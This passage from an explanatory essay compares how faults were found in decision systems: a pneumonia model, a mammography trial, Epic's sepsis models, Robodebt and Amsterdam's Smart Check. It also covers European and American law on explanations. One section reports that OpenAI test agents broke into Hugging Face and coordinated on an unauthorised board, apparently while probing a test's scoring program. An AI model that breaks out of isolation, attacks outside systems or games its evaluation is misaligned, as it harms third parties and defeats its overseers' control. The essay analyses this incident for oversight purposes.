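Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to data from the project on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted a readable model, an additive one with a few extra terms for pairs of facts. It was the most accurate of the models they compared, with an AUC of 0.858. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849.

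The model's curves showed the asthma pattern and two similar ones that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The heart rate curve showed that the rate was recorded as zero for 91 percent of patients, apparently because staff had entered nothing when it was normal.

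#### London's reading of the case

London, who argues that testing should count for more than explanation, denies that the asthma prediction was wrong. The model estimated who would die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and people with asthma were at lower risk with that care. It would have been a mistake to treat this as an estimate of who would die without it. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana agrees that the original model is correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

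Caruana and London draw different lessons from this. Caruana thinks people need to be able to read a model before they rely on it in medicine. London thinks they should work out which question the data can answer, test the model on that question, and use it for nothing else.

London also points out that every patient's outcome in the data reflected the treatment they got, not only those of people with asthma. This is a problem for anyone who repairs a model by hand. A doctor notices the asthma curve because it shows asthma lowering the risk. If extra care had merely halved the apparent danger of diabetes, the diabetes curve would still show a raised risk, and probably nobody would correct it.

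#### Whether testing would have found the danger

The usual test on patient records that the developers had set aside would not have revealed the danger. Hospitals had also sent the asthma patients in those records to intensive care, so the model would have scored well for calling them low-risk.

A randomised trial in which doctors acted on the predictions might have revealed the error, but only after patients had died. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are treated according to the model and 1,000 receive ordinary care, and each group includes 50 people with asthma. If 20 percent of people with asthma die when sent home and 5 percent die in intensive care, about 10 of them would die in the model's group, compared with 2 or 3 in the other. But each group would have about 110 deaths in all, and chance would produce a difference of 14 or more about a third of the time. The researchers would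 probably miss the extra deaths unless they looked at people with asthma separately.

London's rule could have prevented the harm without anyone reading the model, provided someone asked what care the patients in the data had received. In the 1990s, the researchers found the problem by reading an odd rule learned by a different model from the networks they were considering. A hospital can therefore learn something about the data behind a black box by fitting a readable model to the same data.

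### A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could reduce that work without missing more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a neural network.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening with the Transpara software. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Nobody had to understand how it arrived at a score, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

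The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

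| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with the software, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. ecancer presents the 12 percent as a reduction achieved by the software, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it nonsignificant. The trial aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20 percent higher with the software, and it narrowly succeeded. An earlier analysis found that the software reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

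The share of cancers found at screening did rise significantly, but mostly because screening found 76 more cancers rather than because fewer appeared later. If the group with the software had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 78.4 percent. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The position paper reports that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. Longer follow-up should make it clearer whether finding them helped.

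The trial provides the kind of evidence London asks for, and it supports using the software in programmes like Sweden's. But it covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Because it tested the whole arrangement together, it can't show whether the scores or the marks on the images helped more. The results also don't explain any of the 82 cases in which a woman's cancer appeared after screening.

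The result also applies to a particular version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian mammograms, this version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. The newer version seems to be an improvement, but a hospital that installs it will send different women to a single reader. Moving software to a new place can also change how it performs. When a team installed Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the system's cut-off needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

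### The Epic sepsis model

Patients with sepsis are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is among the easier kinds to interpret, so it was opaque mainly because Epic owned it.

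*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used proprietary model for predicting sepsis against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

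The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis, using billing codes to identify cases and the time a clinician intervened to date their onset. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when.

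In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much later predictions affected the AUC. They calculated it several times for 77,582 hospital stays, leaving out more of the later predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Those made before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
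| Those also made before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Those also made before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than chance. This is probably because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record and raise the patient's score. The alert then comes when the doctor already suspects sepsis. Earlier predictions also use less data, which Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for.

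Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits to patients. Such benefits are compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still prompt staff on a busy ward to act sooner.

The researchers discovered that the model depended on clinicians by checking the timing of its predictions, without reading the model. But anyone who had seen antibiotic orders among its inputs would have had good reason to run this test years earlier.

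#### The replacement

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, made of many decision trees, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site, although its mathematics is harder to follow.

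Most alerts were still false. With the cut-off set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

The new model's accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by hospital stay or hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an unadjusted copy on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. When they counted each stay once, using its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within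 eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The first method would count a patient who triggers ten false alerts as one mistake, but a nurse has to deal with all ten. Hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after the first, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could silence a later one that mattered. Their study is a preprint from one hospital group, and adjusting the model to local patients would probably improve the results. Still, a hospital that wants to rely on a model because it is reliable has to decide which of these figures to use as its measure of reliability.

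### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government looked for benefit overpayments by averaging people's yearly income, in a program that became known as Robodebt. The tax office had records of each person's yearly earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight.

Take the fruit picker who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she had no income. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The sum then goes as follows:

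1. She received $500 in each of 13 fortnights, or $6,500, and was entitled to all of it.
2. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight.
3. On that assumption, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, leaving $50 a fortnight.
4. Thirteen payments of $50 come to $650, so the program reports an overpayment of $5,850.

Robodebt used averaged earnings, which could show a debt for someone who owed nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. In many cases, staff had previously asked employers for the actual figures. Under Robodebt, the people accused had to find old payslips themselves, sometimes from years before, and if they couldn't, the averaged figure could stand.

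Finding the fault did not require expertise in computer science. In July 2023, a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, the government did not appeal, and the program continued. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, during a court case. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully demanded about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

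A readable formula therefore protects people only if someone with the power to stop its use is willing to act. The government also had a useful record in the early legal warning, but people outside government could not use it because they had never seen it. Officials could have measured the problem cheaply by checking a few hundred randomly chosen debts against people's payslips.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

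Amsterdam tried much harder to be fair with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look for mistakes or fraud. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint investigation in June 2025. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model like the one in the pneumonia study. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out nationality, gender and age.

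Before using the model, the city checked whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and found that it did so for people who were not Dutch. The developers corrected for this by changing how much each past case counted in training. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also didn't prove better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city dropped it.

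Anyone at the city could look at the model's curves, but they could not show this bias because nationality and gender were not among the inputs. Suppose one input were the number of gaps in an applicant's paperwork. The curve would show how many points each gap added, but not whether women's files had more gaps for harmless reasons. The city had to count the mistakes in each group to find that out. It also had to count them among new applicants, since the correction had worked on the old cases.

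Readability still had some value, because outsiders could examine the model and argue about which facts it should use. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project, and better accuracy alone would not have satisfied people who objected to treating applicants as suspects. The testing of Smart Check succeeded, because a three-month pilot exposed faults that might otherwise have affected applicants for years.

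### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators sometimes have to explain a single event, and a system's average accuracy is little help with that. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning on 26 August.

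The agents' messages and logs let METR reconstruct much of what happened. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Without these records, investigators might have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible but not that so many had worked together.

METR was more tentative about the reason for the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. People can count messages, but they have to infer a purpose from what the agents wrote, and the experiments with planted hints show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. Many agents repeating the same aim to one another is also weak evidence, because some may be copying what they have read.

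Investigators also can't tell from the messages alone whether a particular agent would have joined the attack without them. They would have to rerun that agent with and without the messages, which requires more than a message log contains.

The records were more useful for explaining the attack than for stopping it. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended. To stop such an attack, someone would have to monitor the records while the agents were running and have the authority to shut them down.

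### How people found the errors

| Case | Could people follow the system? | Main problem | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models | The rules and curves, but not the networks | Predictions reflected treatment that patients might lose | Reading a simple model |
| MASAI | No | The trial found no increase in missed cancers or false alarms | Randomised trial |
| First Epic model | Not easily, because it was proprietary | Missed most sepsis cases and followed clinicians' suspicions | Comparing predictions with later diagnoses and their timing |
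| Robodebt | Yes | Assumed steady earnings | Reading the formula and checking payslips |
| Smart Check | Yes | Wrongly flagged some groups more often | Counting mistakes in a pilot |
| OpenAI's agents | Only partly, through what they wrote | Attacked an outside company | The victim's disclosure, then messages and logs |

Reading a system's logic worked best when the fault was a bad assumption that an informed person could recognise, such as that earnings are steady or that asthma lowers a patient's risk. It did not help with Smart Check, whose faults appeared only when the city compared the model's decisions with what investigators found. Measuring outcomes worked for both closed and open systems, but only when researchers chose the right outcome. Epic's first model looked good until researchers asked whether its predictions came early enough to be useful, and the pneumonia networks would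 have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

The outcome tests depended on records, because researchers needed time-stamped orders to date the sepsis predictions. In the Hugging Face case, records were the main evidence of how the agents had worked together. In the Robodebt case, the record contained a clear warning that the people in charge ignored.

This section includes these six cases because they differ in instructive ways. They can't show how often opaque or readable systems fail, or which way of checking finds the most errors, because each became known through an investigation that somebody published. Researchers rarely publish when they read a model and find nothing wrong, and no collection of cases can include a black-box fault that nobody has looked for.

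## Court cases and laws on records and explanations

The people accused under Robodebt had never seen the legal warnings against it. Many countries now require disclosure about such decisions, but the rules differ on whether institutions must provide a record, a trace, an explanation or a justification. Philosophers still dispute whether there is a moral right to explanation, but European law already gives Marta some rights against her bank.

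### When a credit score counts as a decision

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

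Marta's bank refused her because a program compared 23 percent with 20 percent, so Article 22 covers the refusal unless a person really reconsidered it. But many lenders buy scores from an outside agency, which makes it less clear who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the decisions.

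According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led banks to refuse almost every time. The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

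The ruling leaves open how strong the influence has to be. A bank clearly relies on the score if it refuses nearly everyone with a low one, and probably doesn't if it often lends to such people. Many lenders will fall in between.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the judges left it to the German court to decide whether a national statute authorised it. They said such a statute must require suitable statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and protection against discrimination. A lender would need all of these to justify a refusal, but the judges did not say that customers could see the evidence that they were in place.

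### What the customer has to be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. But the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

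An expert for the Viennese court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of answers that earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because most customers could not understand it. A company also can't use a system's complexity as a reason for refusing to explain it.

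This means Marta's bank can't just send her the results of 4,800 tests, which would be a trace, or say that 800 trees are too complicated to explain. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation has to be faithful. But the bank doesn't have to show that refusing her was right.

The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation. The bank could give Marta one about her card balance, but that would not lead her to the other Marta's phone bill. She is more likely to find that bill if the bank has to make clear which data it used.

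Marta can also find the error more simply, by asking the bank and the credit bureau for the data they hold on her. She can then use Article 16 to have the bill corrected. The judges pointed out that the right to check one's personal data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which apply whether or not the decision was automated. This right to a record may help her more than the right to an explanation.

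The Viennese court had also asked whether a customer must be able to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not say that she must, and it did not adopt the expert's list. CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation made her look creditworthy even though she had been refused. She might never have questioned a false explanation that was more plausible.

### Trade secrets

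Both credit agencies said trade secrets prevented them from disclosing more. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that such a law is incompatible with the GDPR.

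An official who has the formula can compare it with the explanation the customer received, which partly makes up for the customer's inability to check that explanation herself. However, this procedure begins only if the company claims that the information is protected. A company that gives a simple but false explanation without making that claim may never have to show anyone the formula.

### Logs, instructions and explanations under the AI Act

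The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists many of them, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The stated aim is "traceability of the functioning" of the system, in the sense of keeping records. The logs have to help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. Their purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

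The article specifies log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, also has a separate part for these systems, with headings on input data and on the people who review the results. A bank could therefore probably comply with Article 12 without logging Marta's phone bill. Kroll's idea of traceability also includes why the makers built a system as they did, and the Act covers design choices in its rules on technical documentation.

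Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If Marta's bank had bought its model, the bank would get this information, but Article 13 would not entitle Marta to see it.

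Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. In the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the right covers most of the systems in Annex III. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

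Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be wholly automated, so it could help Marta if a loan officer considered the model's advice before refusing her. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. The officer might also satisfy it just by stating that the model estimated a high risk and that she agreed.

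### Which AI Act duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies needed to supervise and assess systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

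The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 12 and 13 are in the second section, so neither applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86 (European Commission, *Article 86*). On paper, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave consumers before the change.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems qualify. Someone seeking an explanation could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring as high-risk.

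Article 111 is harder to get around. As reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, it exempts high-risk systems that are in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This covers every high-risk system in use in October 2026. Read literally, the article means Marta's bank doesn't have to answer a request under Article 86 about its present model, even after December 2027, unless it significantly redesigns the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read these provisions differently, and Marta's rights under the GDPR are unaffected.

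### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used neural networks for lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant can obtain a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

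Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the factors it actually considered, so the law requires the explanation to be faithful here too. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. It must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, so the reasons don't have to justify the refusal.

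The commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose Marta gets 10 points for her time at her address and 22 for her card balance:

| | Time at address | Card balance |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's points | 10 | 22 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 30 |
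| Average for those who just passed | 14 | 29 |

She loses most on her address when compared with all applicants (10 points against 8), and most on her card balance when compared with those who just passed (7 against 4). Both methods are acceptable, and the first ranks the factors as SHAP with independent draws would. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but an 800-tree model has no separate points for each factor, so it isn't clear what the results should be similar to.

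In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders can't use the complexity of their models as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. Such circulars are guidance and don't create duties by themselves. The bureau has since moved away from governing by guidance and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders can't assume that older circulars reflect its current policy. But they must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the bureau can't repeal by changing its guidance.

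Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help more with the phone bill. If a credit report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used a private company's secret software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers who scored low. Several teachers and their union sued. In 2017 a federal court refused to throw out their claim that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

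The problem was that teachers could not check their scores. The company did not release its formulas or code, and the district had not verified the results itself. The district had also told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

The court did not order the company to reveal its secrets, but said that if a secret formula makes fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. The teachers had a case because they could not verify the calculation of their scores, but the court rejected their separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for decisions. It reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use quite crude tools.

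The parties settled later that year, before trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, but it probably helped the teachers more than an explanatory letter would have.

### State v. Loomis

A year earlier, Wisconsin's supreme court had accepted the use in sentencing of a risk score with a secret formula. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a stolen car and a police chase. The judge saw a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, and mentioned it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS would not disclose the formula.

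The court upheld the sentence. It said that Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score. The sentencing judge had also said he would have given the same sentence without the score. The court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include written warnings that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

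The warnings are accurate, but a judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk for some defendants still doesn't know whether it did so for Loomis, or by how much. Loomis could correct a wrong input, as Marta could correct the phone bill, but he could not object to the weight the formula gave to a correct input. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

### Whether explanations help the person who receives them

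| Rule or case | Record | Reasoning trace | Explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Her own data | Not required | How the system used her data | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Event logs, but not for her | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for the deployer | Not required | Help for the deployer in reading outputs | Accuracy figures for the deployer |
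| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Not required | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not required |
| American credit law | The credit report, if the lender used one | Not required | The principal reasons | Not required in the notice |
| Houston | Enough to verify a score | Possibly, if verifying needs it | Not decided | A crude method is enough |
| Loomis | His answers and public records | Not required | Not required | Warnings about the score |

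None of these rules gives the affected person the right to a justification that Babic and colleagues want. Lawmakers have mostly chosen explanation instead, and Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue in *Lost in Translation* that this was a mistake. They write that giving reasons in law is meant to make the decision-maker decide more carefully, show respect for the person affected, help her challenge the decision, and strengthen the authority of the system that made it.

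They think software-generated explanations achieve only the last of these. A judge who has to write down her reasons may notice that they are weak, but a model doesn't care what anyone thinks of its reasons. The generated text also isn't what the law has traditionally meant by an explanation, so it does little to help the person affected challenge the decision. It can still lead that person to trust the system, and an institution could exploit that trust.

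Results on post hoc methods support much of this, since a bank can often choose among several technically correct explanations. Loomis shows the related danger that warnings may make a secret score seem properly supervised without giving the defendant any way to test it.

But the first part of the argument leaves out the people who choose the model. A lender that must tell applicants it refused them because of the age of their car may be embarrassed enough to stop using that factor. Generated explanations can also help people challenge a decision. If Marta's letter cites a missed payment and she has never missed one, she can dispute that specific claim. But few of these rules give her a way to detect a false explanation, which is what she needs most.

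### Enforcement so far

German data protection authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain refusals. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros. The bank's program had rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit rating, and when he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros over similar refusals. In the United States, Massachusetts reached a 2.5 million dollar settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 over allegations about its automated lending and the notices it sent to people it refused.

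Individuals may have to wait a long time for an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

Authorities can't yet enforce the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems, because the first of them don't apply until December 2027. People can complain to a national supervisory authority if they think someone has broken a part of the Act that already applies, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in mid-2026 that several member states hadn't appointed one.
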